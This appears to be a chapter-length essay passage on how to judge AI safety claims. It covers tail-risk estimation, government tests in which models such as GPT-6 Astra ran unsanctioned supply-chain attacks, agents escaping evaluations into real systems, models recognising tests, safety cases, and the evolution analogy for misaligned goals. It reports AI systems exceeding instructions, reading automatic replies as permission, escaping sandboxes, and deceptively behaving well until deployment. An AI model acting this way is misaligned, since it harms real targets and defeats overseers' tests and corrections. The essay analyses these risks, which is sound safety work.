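Testers can also search for bad queries by adjusting the wording until the model misbehaves. Jones and colleagues describe two ways this can mislead. The search may find a query so strange that no user would ever send it, or it may miss a danger because the testers searched among the wrong kinds of query. The first mistake matters more for a claim about likely scenarios than for one whose relevant scenarios include anything an adversary could send, because an adversary can run the same search.

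### Estimating a chance without finding an example

This kind of forecast requires some queries with a measurable chance of producing the behaviour. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* deals with failures so rare that testers may never find an input that causes one. If a system fails on one input in a trillion, a billion random tests have a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

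The research center imagines an AI engineering assistant that reads a project description and suggests an action. A second program, the detector, flags any action that would cause large-scale harm. The goal is to estimate the chance that the detector flags the assistant's suggestion when the description comes from a stated process, D. Usually a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its faults, looks for particular descriptions that lead to harmful suggestions, and developers then train the assistant to handle those. The research center proposes to treat the red team itself as D. A red team that has found nothing may still succeed on its next attempt, and the developer wants to know how likely that is.

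One could estimate the probability of an event too rare to show up in tests by examining the network's internal workings. Suppose a detector flags an action only when 20 internal quantities are all too large at once, and each is too large on 1 input in 100. Sampling can measure each of these rates. If the quantities are independent, the chance that all 20 are too large is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to measure directly. But if the same feature of the input makes all 20 too large together, the chance is 1 in 100.

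More generally, one can start with the distribution of inputs, approximate the distribution of values in the network's first layer, use that to approximate the second layer, and continue until the detector's answer. The research center considers this scheme fundamentally flawed, partly because it discards information about how the network computed each value. For example, a network might compute a complicated yes-or-no answer from its input, compute the same answer again in the next layer, and check whether the two agree. They always agree, but a calculation that treats them as unrelated gives a 50% chance of agreement. In the experiments done by then, the approach had not beaten importance sampling, in which testers draw risky inputs more often than they occur and then correct the count.

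Even a rough estimate could help detect a system that behaves well in training only in order to cause harm later. If such a system is good at recognising tests, a red team will probably never catch it. But it would sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity, so it would be more likely to cause harm in tests than an honest system, which would take a catastrophic action only by accident. The estimate needs only enough accuracy to tell the two apart. This requires a detector with at least some chance of noticing the harmful action, and nobody yet knows how to build one that is reliable enough.

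Any such estimate applies to D, and the research center acknowledges that it may be a poor guide to what happens in practice. The center suggests widening D by adding random noise to the training inputs or having other AI systems modify them. With enough noise, D includes every possible input, but nearly all of those inputs will be unlike anything a user would send.

How wide D needs to be depends on how much it can differ from the inputs in use. Suppose that D gives every input at least 1/K of its probability in use. Each failing input then contributes at most K times as much to the failure rate in use as to the rate under D, so the failure rate in use is at most K times the rate under D. If the invoice agent is tested on half forged and half genuine invoices, and each kind resembles its counterpart in use, K is at most 2, whatever share of a customer's invoices are forged. Every such customer's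 failure rate is therefore at most twice the test rate. If D is pure random text, K is so large that the bound is useless.

If D gives zero probability to an input that will occur in use, no K works. The research center describes the worst case. A system that aims to cause harm may expect an input that its testers can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it predicts somebody will eventually solve. Adding noise won't generate the solution. The center hopes to understand future inputs "as well as the AI system" does, but there is no method for this yet.

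### The same model under different conditions

A test also fixes the safeguards, the instructions and the surroundings, and changing any of them can change the rate. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, which describes a test it ran before OpenAI released the model. AISI asked the model to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, and other language models simulated everything the model dealt with, so nothing it did reached a real system. AISI also switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

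The tests measured how often models completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. How strongly the GPT-5.5 result supports a low rate depends on the number of runs, since 100 runs without an attack would still be consistent with a true rate of 3%.

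All the runs used a situation that AISI chose because AI systems had already gone out of bounds in it elsewhere, so 29.2% is not an estimate of the chance that Astra attacks someone when a customer uses it. But the result does refute the relevant-scenario claim that the model, without its classifiers, stays within its task in any cybersecurity evaluation. Astra still completed an attack occasionally when AISI gave it stricter instructions that confined the task to certain local systems.

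Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A human supervisor might have refused, and the rate of attacks might then have been much lower.

A different simulation reversed the order of the two models. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. If both models faced the same tasks, Astra received fewer than half as many flags as Sol, yet it was more than four times as likely to complete an attack in AISI's test. Which model is safer for a buyer therefore depends on the work it will do.

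A measured rate also depends on what testers count. In July 2026 some of AISI's evaluations reached the live internet. The programmer Simon Willison quotes AISI's account, which lists 19 instances of unsanctioned action by AI agents across 122 attempts at two challenges. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports such action in 10 of 122 runs. The two figures are compatible if some runs contained several instances. The first gives about 16 instances per 100 runs and the second gives 8% of runs, so a reader's impression may differ considerably depending on which one they see. Neither of the models involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale in the configuration that AISI tested.

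That incident also shows that a test can itself become a scenario. Help Net Security reports that, in the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. A misconfiguration had left another company's testing environment connected to the open internet. Agents that OpenAI was evaluating had also escaped and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing machine learning models. A safety claim that covers only customers' use of a model would leave out all of this harm, which happened before or apart from any sale. A company that runs many risky evaluations should count them as part of its exposure.

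Test conditions can distort a result in both directions at once. In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a hardened simulated company network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), both succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Success was easier because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had no security staff to respond, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI also noted that the models might have done better with a larger budget or a human guiding them.

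According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also pointed out that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. A company with weak defences therefore can't dismiss the result just because the test was artificial.

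### When the system recognises a test

AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its September results. Astra may have noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated and behaved differently as a result. The same problem could make every method above unreliable, because a system that can tell tests from use may fail at a different rate in each.

The rule of three can be extended to an agent that recognises some of its tests. Suppose the invoice agent recognises a share r of its n tests, never fails in those, and otherwise fails at the same rate as in use. Only the other n(1 − r) tests provide evidence about use, so if the agent passes all n, the bound on its failure rate in use is 3/(n(1 − r)) instead of 3/n. If it passes 3,000 tests but recognises 90% of them, the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no bound. Running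 more tests helps only if some are realistic enough that the agent doesn't recognise them as tests, and the developer may not know how many are.

Recognising a test could also make a system look more dangerous than it is. A model that takes its surroundings for a simulation may attack a target because it believes that no one can get hurt. If so, its attack rate in an obvious simulation will overstate the danger in ordinary use. But a model that can mistake real people for simulated ones is dangerous in a different way, because it may attack them in the belief that it is harming no one. In AISI's July incident, the targets were real, and it was unclear how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

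After reviewing the transcripts and considering earlier incidents, AISI concluded that Astra could "possibly" attempt such behaviour outside a simulation. This is a weak conclusion compared with the precise figure of 29.2%, but it is about as much as the evidence supports. OpenAI has since proposed that developers track how often their models recognise tests. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers would also set thresholds for this rate, beyond which they would stop. Measuring the rate would let them apply a correction like the one above, though they may miss cases where a model suspects a test but doesn't mention it.

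### What developers' published claims cover

In other industries, a company that wants to run a dangerous system often has to write a safety case first. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". Under this definition, the company has to say which scenarios its safety claim covers.

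OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies the idea to an earlier stage. It argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run for their most advanced models. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of ability adds complexity that makes them hard to do as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not use inside the company or by the public. The context is therefore one training run with its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment), permissions and monitors, so a customer can't treat such a case as evidence that the finished model is safe in her firm.

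OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Reviewers consider whether all the protections together are sufficient for the model's abilities and its access at that stage. At least on paper, this stops the company from giving a model more access just because it passed an earlier review.

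AISI ran its September test with the classifiers off, so a review of all the protections together concerns a different system. OpenAI could claim that Astra is safe as deployed without disputing the 29.2%. If the classifiers miss 1 in 100 attempted attacks, and their misses are unrelated to the model's conduct, about 0.3% of runs like AISI's would end in a completed attack. But a model may get better at disguising an attack as it gets better at carrying one out, and then simply multiplying the two rates would not give the right figure. AISI warned that sandboxes and monitoring could become less reliable as models improve at escaping and become harder to oversee.

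During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating models from the internet, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox. This is close to a test of relevant scenarios, where the relevant scenarios are those an adversary could reach and the adversary is the current models. A sandbox that withstands them has passed only for their level of skill. The next model may be more skilled, so the test needs repeating with each advance in ability, preferably before the new model has been in the sandbox for long.

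OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets the scope of the company's formal risk assessments. It applies to covered models that the company has deployed externally. It also applies to some internal deployments, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight.

The clearest figure for the period a safety claim covers comes from a news summary, Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. According to the summary, OpenAI commits under EU rules to reconsider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or if new connections to other software increase the risk.

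A six-month interval between reviews does not account for how many queries the model answers. At a billion queries a day, it answers about 180 billion in six months. A behaviour with a one-in-a-billion chance per query would occur about 180 times before the review. By the rule of three, a tester would need 3 billion queries without the behaviour to show that its rate was no higher than one in a billion. A company could schedule the next review by number of queries as well as by date.

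## The analogy with evolution

A developer can't run a model on its next few billion queries in advance. Some researchers therefore look for a case in which a long process of optimisation has already met conditions very different from those in which it worked. Their usual example is the human species, and the argument goes like this:

1. For hundreds of thousands of years, natural selection favoured humans with high inclusive genetic fitness. This is an organism's success in passing on its genes, counting its effect on the reproduction of relatives.
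2. Humans don't pursue inclusive genetic fitness. Many use contraception, for instance, and have fewer children than they could raise.
3. So training a system on a target need not produce a system that pursues that target.

The conclusion is modest, because a single counterexample is enough to establish "need not", and the agent that ran past its coin is a counterexample. Evolution is also worth examining because no other known process has produced minds as capable as ours. If those minds departed from evolution's target once they became clever enough, very capable AI systems might do the same.

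The best-known version of the analogy comes from Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin*, which Kaj Sotala quotes in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. In Yudkowsky's account, human behaviour stayed in line with fitness even after people took up farming. Then a burst of new technology, including contraception, came much too fast for selection to respond, and many of the conditions that had tied human desires to reproduction failed at the same time. Humans would then be an example of pseudo-alignment in a species rather than a network.

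"Pursue" in the second premise can mean two things. If it means consciously aiming for fitness, the premise is true of nearly everyone who ever lived, since biologists only introduced the concept in 1964. Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, considers this reading pedantic, because an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin was pursuing fitness as directly as a human mind then could. "Pursue" can also mean having desires that lead people to do what raises their fitness. Contraception is evidence only about the premise in this second sense, in which it can be true in some scenarios and false in others.

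### Four sets of scenarios

The verdict also depends on the standard for success. One standard is that human desires keep the population going, and a stricter one is that people leave about as many descendants as they could.

| Scenarios | Do human desires keep the population going? | Do people leave about as many descendants as they could? |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestral environments | yes | perhaps roughly |
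| History so far | yes | no, at least in rich countries |
| The next few centuries | uncertain | probably not |
| All technology humans could reach | not in every case | no |

People in ancestral environments also limited their families. Sotala cites anthropologists' reports that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children, and that 54 of 141 births in one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia ended in infanticide. Such practices can be consistent with fitness, because a mother who has to carry a small child all day may bring more children to adulthood if she keeps fewer of them. Recent foragers are imperfect evidence about people 100,000 years ago, but the species survived, so its desires must have served reproduction well enough for that.

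The two standards lead to opposite conclusions about history so far. There are over eight billion humans. A commenter on Cannell's post put world fertility at 2.3 children per woman, above the roughly 2.1 that keeps a population stable. In a 2022 poll that Sotala cites, all but 22% of people had children or wanted them. But another commenter observed that people who know how far donating sperm or eggs would spread their genes usually don't donate. If men pursued fitness above all else, they would pay their life savings to donate sperm. The stricter standard measures regret, as in the mouse experiments, so a man who has two children but could have had hundreds through a sperm bank has done very badly by it.

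The population could grow or shrink over the next few centuries. In a simple example, 1% of women belong to families that want many children and raise three each, while all other women raise 1.5. If every child adopts her parents' habits, the ratio of large families to the rest doubles each generation. Large families become the majority after seven generations, or about 190 years, and the population starts growing again. But if half of their children adopt the habits of the majority, the share of large families never rises. Nobody knows how closely children in 2200 will follow their parents' habits.

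The last set includes every technology humans could develop. Some of these would end biological reproduction. For example, people might copy their minds into computers and leave no DNA behind. Others, such as artificial wombs, would let one person have a million children, which almost nobody would want. The second premise is certainly true if it has to hold in only one such scenario. But this result is weak because almost anything fails somewhere in a set this large. The claim that a system falls short of full alignment is weak for the same reason.

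### How much the age of contraception weighs

To reach a single verdict on human history, we have to decide how much each period counts. If we weight periods by their length, modern contraception looks like a brief exception, because it has been widely available for only about 60 of the 300,000 years humans have existed, or 0.02% of the time.

Human births are spread unevenly over those years. In 2022 the Population Reference Bureau estimated that about 117 billion people had ever been born. About 130 million babies have been born each year over the past six decades, or about 7.8 billion in total. The age of contraception therefore contains about 6.7% of all human births, more than 300 times its share of the years.

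The bureau starts its count about 190,000 years ago, but an earlier start would make little difference. If 100,000 people lived at any one time in the preceding 110,000 years, with 80 births per 1,000 people a year, they would add fewer than a billion births. Whether we count births or lives matters more. About 3.3 billion people were alive in 1965, and many of them went on to have children, or avoid having them, with modern contraception available. Including them raises the share to between 9% and 10%. The share of years lived is higher still, because many people in earlier centuries died in infancy. If people born before 1965 lived 20 years on average, the past six decades contain about a seventh of all the years that humans have lived. All these figures include many people who had no access to modern contraception.

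| What we count | Share in the age of contraception |
|---|---|
| Calendar years | 0.02% |
| Generations | about 0.02% |
| Births | about 6.7% |
| People alive at some point in the period | 9% to 10% |
| Years of life, on the assumption above | about 14% |

Each figure suits a different question. Natural selection changes a population from one generation to the next, and only about two of some 11,000 human generations have had modern contraception, so the 0.02% is a reasonable measure of how little time selection has had to respond. Counting lives is the better way to measure how often human desires have operated where contraception was common. A critic who cites the 0.02% to dismiss contraception as a brief exception and a defender who replies that it affects one human birth in fifteen may therefore both be right.

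The weights also depend on when we stop counting births. If humans survive for another 10,000 years with 100 million births a year and keep contraception throughout, about 90% of all human births will occur in the age of contraception, and ancestral environments will be the exception.

### The environment that fitness refers to

Philosophers of biology face a version of this problem with fitness. Thick fur raises an animal's fitness in a cold climate and lowers it in a hot one, so a statement about fitness has to specify an environment. Many philosophers treat fitness as a propensity, a probabilistic tendency to survive and leave offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* explains that this makes fitness similar to fragility. A fit animal may be killed by lightning before it reproduces, just as a fragile vase may never break. Philosophers who hold this view still need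 a rule for which conditions to include in the environment when they assess an animal's fitness.

In 2009, Marshall Abrams called this the problem of the reference environment. He granted that biologists manage well enough with an intuitive idea of an environment, but argued that a general account of fitness and selection needs principles for deciding what to include in it.

Millstein (2014) discusses a 1954 study of land snails by Arthur Cain and Philip Sheppard. The two biologists seem to have thought that selection took place within small, uniform habitats, where one kind of background favoured one appearance. In a colony that covered several kinds of vegetation, these effects would tend to cancel out, so Cain and Sheppard avoided places with mixed vegetation. A biologist who looked only at the whole colony could miss the selection in its parts.

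Abrams offered two solutions, each for a different question. The first specifies the overall environment for selection among the types present in a population over a stated period. For the human desire for children between 300,000 and 10,000 years ago, this would include droughts, predators and the difficulty of carrying infants, but not the contraceptive pill. The second specifies an environment relevant to the extinction of types, which matters for some kinds of long-term evolution. If we asked whether people with little desire for children will eventually disappear, we would need to include conditions that could eliminate them, even if those conditions haven't occurred yet.

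The first solution resembles a likely-scenario claim with a time horizon, and the second resembles a relevant-scenario claim that selects scenarios by their severity. People who make the argument from evolution base its first premise on an environment of the first kind, then often test its second premise on the whole future of the species. This is legitimate if they are pointing out that the two environments differ, but it is a mistake if they treat them as one environment in which selection had a single, fixed target.

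Fitness should also be defined relative to a time interval, as Abrams (2009) proposed in *The Unity of Fitness*. Type A is fitter than type B over an interval if A is more likely than B to have had the larger proportional increase in frequency by the end. A type may be fitter over a short interval and less fit over a longer one, for example if it multiplies quickly and then exhausts a resource it needs. Similarly, a strong sex drive combined with little interest in children may have been fit over an interval ending in 1900 and may be unfit over one ending in 2200.

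Some philosophers had objected to long-term definitions because selection has no foresight. Abrams replied that long-term probabilities follow from short-term ones. If we know the chance that a population in state i will be in state j one generation later, the chance of reaching state k in two generations is

Pr₂(k given i) = the sum over every j of Pr₁(j given i) × Pr₁(k given j).

Repeating the step gives the chances for any later generation. Long-term fitness is then a mathematical property of causes that act in each generation, so it requires no foresight. In its simple form, the calculation assumes that the one-generation chances stay the same. Someone who knew those chances for people 50,000 years ago could have calculated the chances for much later generations, but the results would not have accounted for the contraceptive pill.

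Abrams also tried to keep an organism's fitness constant as its circumstances changed, by making fitness conditional on events. Takacs and Bourrat (2021), in *Fitness*, describe a species in which type A does better than type B if it finds a rare, nutritious food, and worse if it doesn't. Suppose that A survives 80% of the time with the food and 20% without it, while B survives 60% of the time with the food and 50% without it. These relative fitnesses stay the same whatever happens to a particular animal.

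But if 60% of the animals find the food, both types survive 56% of the time overall. One biologist could then report selection for A among the animals that found the food and selection for B among the rest, while another reports no selection overall. Takacs and Bourrat argue that conditional fitness can in this way fail to settle whether selection occurs, which is another instance of the reference class problem.

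### Forecasting long-term fitness

Counting offspring in the next generation to avoid choosing an interval can mislead biologists. The encyclopedia gives an example from Robert Brandon. One organism and all its descendants have two offspring every year. In a second line, each has one offspring in odd years and three in even years, so both lines average two. After ten generations, the first has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, descendants and the second has 3⁵, or 243. (The encyclopedia gives 512 for the first, which is one doubling short.) The second line falls behind because numbers multiply over generations, so a year with three offspring doesn't make up for a year with one.

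Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey went to the opposite extreme and defined fitness over an unlimited future. They consider every possible line of descent ω from an organism, with its probability Pr(ω) and its size φ(ω, t) after time t. With a sum in place of their integral, the fitness is

F = exp(limit, as t grows, of (1/t) × the sum of Pr(ω) × ln φ(ω, t)).

This is the long-run growth factor, averaged over everything that could happen. It takes account of variation like that in Brandon's example, and nobody can change the answer by choosing a convenient period. But if every possible line eventually dies out, F is zero, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and the measure no longer separates fit organisms from unfit ones. Takacs and Bourrat add that a measure over infinite time is unlikely to match the differences that drive selection over the first hundred generations or so, which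 is a much longer period than the two generations covered by the age of contraception.

Doulcier, Takacs and Bourrat (2020), in *Taming fitness*, argue that no single number can forecast long-term success in general. They use a game to explain the main difficulty. A red coin nearly always lands heads and a blue coin nearly always lands tails. A die decides which coin the players toss, and one player scores a point for each head. The players stand for dark and light moths, the coins for forests with dark or light bark, and the die for whatever decides whether a factory blackens the trees.

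Suppose that each coin lands on its favoured side 90% of the time:

| When the coin can change | Long-run points per toss for the heads player |
|---|---|
| The players roll for a coin before every toss | 0.5 |
| The players switch coins only after rolling a six | 0.5, whichever coin comes first |
| The players roll once and keep that coin forever | 0.9 or 0.1 |

In the first two versions, averaging over both coins gives the right forecast. In the third, the average is still 0.5, but no single game settles at 0.5. An average over several environments predicts the future only if the population can keep returning to each of them.

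This also shows why the shares of human history are a poor forecast. People may give up a particular contraceptive, but the knowledge of how to prevent pregnancy will probably never disappear, so the change looks more like the third version than the others. Suppose that human desires lead to 2.1 surviving children per woman without modern contraception and 1.5 with it. The average weighted by births is about 2.06, which would make a population grow by about a third in ten generations. If contraception stays and desires don't change, the population will fall to about 6% of its original size in that time. Weighting by years instead of births gives an even worse forecast.

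Extending the period until environments recur causes another problem, because genes mutate. Over thousands of generations, dark moths have light descendants and vice versa. The first moth's colour then has almost no effect on how many distant descendants it has, so both colours end up with the same long-term fitness. Doulcier and colleagues conclude that a useful measure needs a period long enough for the population to reach all the environments it covers, but short enough that mutation hasn't turned the competing types into one another.

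There may be no such period, because organisms change their environments. Ferns grow well in the shade of an old rainforest, but after someone clears it, pioneer plants do better until they have rebuilt the soil, which allows the ferns to return. A fair comparison of the two must cover whole cycles of clearing and regrowth. For cyanobacteria and mammals, the period would have to be long enough to reverse the change in the atmosphere that cyanobacteria began about 2.4 billion years ago. Over such a long period, it would make no difference whether a line of descent started with a bacterium or a mammal.

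Humans, too, invented the contraception that changed the effects of their desires. Doulcier and colleagues still see a place for forecasts in biology, and recommend methods that calculate fitness over a period in which the environment is steady, work out what changes as a result, and then calculate again. For human reproduction, that means forecasting a few generations at a time. Similarly, the company with the invoice agent would have to renew its safety claim whenever the agent's surroundings changed.

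### Whether human numbers settle the matter

Cannell thinks the example of evolution supports the opposite conclusion from the one it is used to argue for. He was answering Nate Soares, who wrote that apes ate and mated because of hunger and pleasure, and that when their descendants became able to reason about genetic fitness, they invented condoms instead of adopting fitness as a goal. Cannell replies that Soares is criticising a detail of the design and ignoring the score, which is the number of copies of a species' genes. If a typical species of great ape scores 1, he estimates that humans score more than 10,000. If greater intelligence tended to turn a species against its own reproduction, he would expect to find the remains of intelligent species that died out this way, and there are none.

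One commenter replies that population size is the wrong standard. Within a population, selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the population grows. Suppose that carriers of a certain gene always have 10% more surviving children than other people, but that the gene makes life harder for everyone as it spreads. At first, women without it have an average of 2.2 surviving children and carriers have 2.42. By the time everyone carries it, the average is 1.76 and the population is shrinking. The gene spread anyway because its carriers had more surviving children than non-carriers at every stage. By the standard of relative frequency, population growth or decline doesn't show whether people pursue what selection favoured.

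Cannell answers that selection also acts between groups and species, so a gene this harmful could bring down the population that carries it. He also thinks the exact measure hardly matters, since humans have been successful on any reasonable one. His critics reply that selection between species is much weaker than selection within them, and that Cannell's standard is an outcome that happened to be extreme. They have the better case about what selection favours, but the standard that matters for AI depends on what one is worried about. Someone who fears that AI will destroy humanity may well care whether human minds drove the outcome they were selected for down to zero, and so far they haven't.

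Cannell's critics point out that his argument depends heavily on the words "so far". Another commenter argues that human history to date is what we would expect whether evolution had been selecting for copies of genes in DNA or for copies of the same information in any form, including a computer simulation. If people one day move into computers, humans will score zero on the first objective and perhaps very highly on the second. We can't tell from the past which of these was the target, because the two have never diverged. Cannell replies that such futures are speculation and can't serve as evidence. It would indeed be circular to assume that humans will abandon DNA in order to prove that trained minds abandon their targets, but it would be equally premature to count the future as a success.

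The missing ruins are also weaker evidence than they seem. As far as anyone knows, only one species has reached human intelligence, and it has survived so far. If each such species had the same chance of failure, a single success would rule out only failure rates above 95%, at the usual level of confidence. Even that overstates the evidence, because a species that had died out would have nobody left to count it. Cannell acknowledges this selection effect. A reply to him adds that ruins would also be missing if intelligent species often failed in this way but rarely arose.

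### Whether fitness was ever the target

Sotala questions the first premise instead. In his view, selection favours particular traits, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them. Peppered moths in England were mostly light until factories blackened the trees, then mostly dark, then light again when the air became cleaner. Selection favoured different colours at different times, though we can also say that it favoured fitness throughout.

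He illustrates this with an imaginary breeder who likes light moths. She starts with 100 moths that carry 120 copies of a gene for lightness and 80 copies of a gene for darkness. She breeds all the light moths, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones, and each moth that breeds passes on 100 gene copies. The next generation has 5,400 copies of the lightness gene and 2,600 of the darkness gene. Each original copy of the lightness gene has therefore left 45 copies on average, and each original copy of the darkness gene has left 32.5. These numbers are the genes' fitnesses. The breeder was aiming at lightness, and the fitnesses measure how strongly she preferred it, so it would be odd to say that she was aiming at fitness.

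The encyclopedia quotes a similar view from Mohan Matthen and André Ariew, who wrote that the kind of fitness biologists use for prediction "is a measure of evolutionary change not a cause". Defenders of the propensity view disagree, since they regard fitness as part of what causes differences in reproduction. This dispute about causes doesn't settle whether selection has a target. Natural selection doesn't have a target the way a breeder does, but the argument requires only some quantity that selection tended to raise in one environment and that the resulting creatures don't pursue in another.

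A commenter on Sotala's post makes a good case that reproduction is such a quantity. The breeder chooses a colour and then arranges for moths of that colour to survive, whereas in a forest a colour spreads because moths of that colour survive and reproduce better. When the bark changes, the favoured colour changes too, but it is still the one that helps moths survive and reproduce. Sotala replies with the example of bacteria that benefit from producing a poison and its antidote when few others do, and from stopping once their rivals are immune. He compares this to rewarding a program for winning at Go and then, once it wins regularly, rewarding it for losing. But the bacteria always spread by leaving more descendants than their rivals, so the commenter's point applies to them too.

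Sotala then argues that humans still want what selection made them want, including sex, children, their children's safety, status and stories. How many children people have depends on how they weigh these desires, and they have always adjusted the number to their circumstances. Foragers prefer small families because children are a burden to them, while farmers prefer large ones because they can put children to work. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that wealth is making modern people more like foragers. If so, today's small families come from the same system of desires working as it always has.

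This may plausibly explain people's motives, but it doesn't show that acting on them still increases fitness. A forager who limits her family may end up with more surviving grandchildren, while a modern couple with good health care and one child probably won't. Similarly, the agent that ran to the right kept behaving as it always had after the coin's position changed.

In the discussion below his post, Sotala separates a weak and a strong version of the argument. He accepts the weak one, which says that a desire that selection produced because of its effects will keep operating when those effects change, so we have no particular reason to expect a trained system to keep serving its original target in new conditions. The strong version says we should expect the system's behaviour to depart from the target beyond recognition. He rejects this because most people still want children and look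 after them. The commenter replies that the weak version is sufficient for the argument. The weak version is enough to show that there is a danger, but estimating its size would require knowing how different the new conditions will be.

Sotala is also hopeful about AI because developers can choose one target and keep to it, whereas selection gave humans a mixture of competing desires. He suggests that an AI trained only to care about human well-being might keep its aim even better than people have kept theirs. The coin agent counts against this. Its reward never changed either, but a constant target doesn't help when pursuing a substitute earns the same reward in the training scenarios.

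### The debate since 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the analogy to a wider public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). In one of their examples, human ancestors who liked sweet things got more energy, but their descendants now sweeten drinks with sucralose, which provides almost none. An observer who knew only the ancestral environment would have found sucralose very hard to predict, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a powerful AI's eventual preferences to be just as hard to predict from its training.

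The philosopher William MacAskill replied that month that the comparison has limited value. AI developers try to produce systems that behave well in unfamiliar situations, whereas evolution had no goal of producing creatures that would keep pursuing fitness in unfamiliar environments. Developers can also observe a system in a very wide range of environments, including some designed to bring out bad behaviour. Natural selection could act only in environments that existed, so it could not prepare humans for the pill.

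This difference is important, and the coin agent did improve once researchers varied the coin's position in training. But developers can only build environments they have thought of. They could have thought of moving the coin, but it is less clear that anyone could list the options open to a system much more intelligent than its developers. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the trouble to come from those options.

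Carlsmith answers the book by distinguishing odd behaviour on hypothetical inputs from catastrophe on actual ones, and this distinction applies to humans too. There has always been some possible environment in which human desires would fail to produce children, but for nearly all of history this fault was harmless to reproduction because that environment didn't exist. His point about concepts also fits parental love, which has to withstand only the pressures it meets. It withstood those of forager life and still does fairly well today, but a world with many new ways to spend a life would test it much harder. Both sides can accept this description, but they disagree about how soon an AI would meet its equivalent of contraception and whether its developers would have time to notice and correct the fault.

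### Whether selection has anything like deployment

A developer can usually say when training stopped and deployment began. Natural selection has never stopped, so it isn't obvious which part of human history should correspond to deployment.

One answer is that every individual life counts as a deployment, since a person's genes are set at conception and change little afterwards. On this view, there have been about 117 billion human deployments, most of them into surroundings very like those of the parents. People born since the 1960s entered surroundings to which selection had barely begun to respond. This comparison fits the argument well, but it leaves out learning. A child's brain keeps changing for many years, so a newborn is more like a network about to start training than a finished one. For this reason, several people in the discussion of Cannell's post regard learning within a lifetime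 as a closer match for machine learning than evolution is.

The other answer is that a species is always in training. The age of contraception is then the latest part of that training, and humans are two updates past a large change in conditions. A system often performs badly at that point, and this is little evidence of how it will behave after another hundred updates. One commenter makes this point about humans, calling natural selection "error correcting" because groups that have few children shrink and other groups come to make up the population.

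That correction may come too late to matter. A human generation takes about 25 years, and a new technology can spread around the world in less. Another commenter notes that a society that changes faster than selection acts can also resist selection, for example by persuading the children of large families to have small ones. People might later edit their genes, or do without genes altogether, which would end selection on human DNA. A trained system that could stop its developers from retraining it would be in a similar position.

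Retraining an AI system can take days, so its developers could correct it far faster than natural selection corrects a species. The human case is therefore poor evidence about a system that people watch closely and retrain often, as long as its mistakes are reversible and it can't interfere with the corrections. The human case is better evidence about a system whose circumstances change faster than anyone can retrain it, or one whose first serious mistake would be irreversible.

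We can't tell from biology how long a period the second premise should cover. For an invoice agent, we could compare the candidate horizons by asking how long customers would rely on it. But nobody relies on humans to maximise their genetic fitness, or suffers a loss when they don't, so anyone using the analogy has to take the period from the AI system they are worried about. If its developers will review it after a month, the natural comparison is with the first generations after contraception arrived, when most people still had children. If nobody will ever be able to correct it, the comparison is with everything humans might eventually do, most of which hasn't happened yet.
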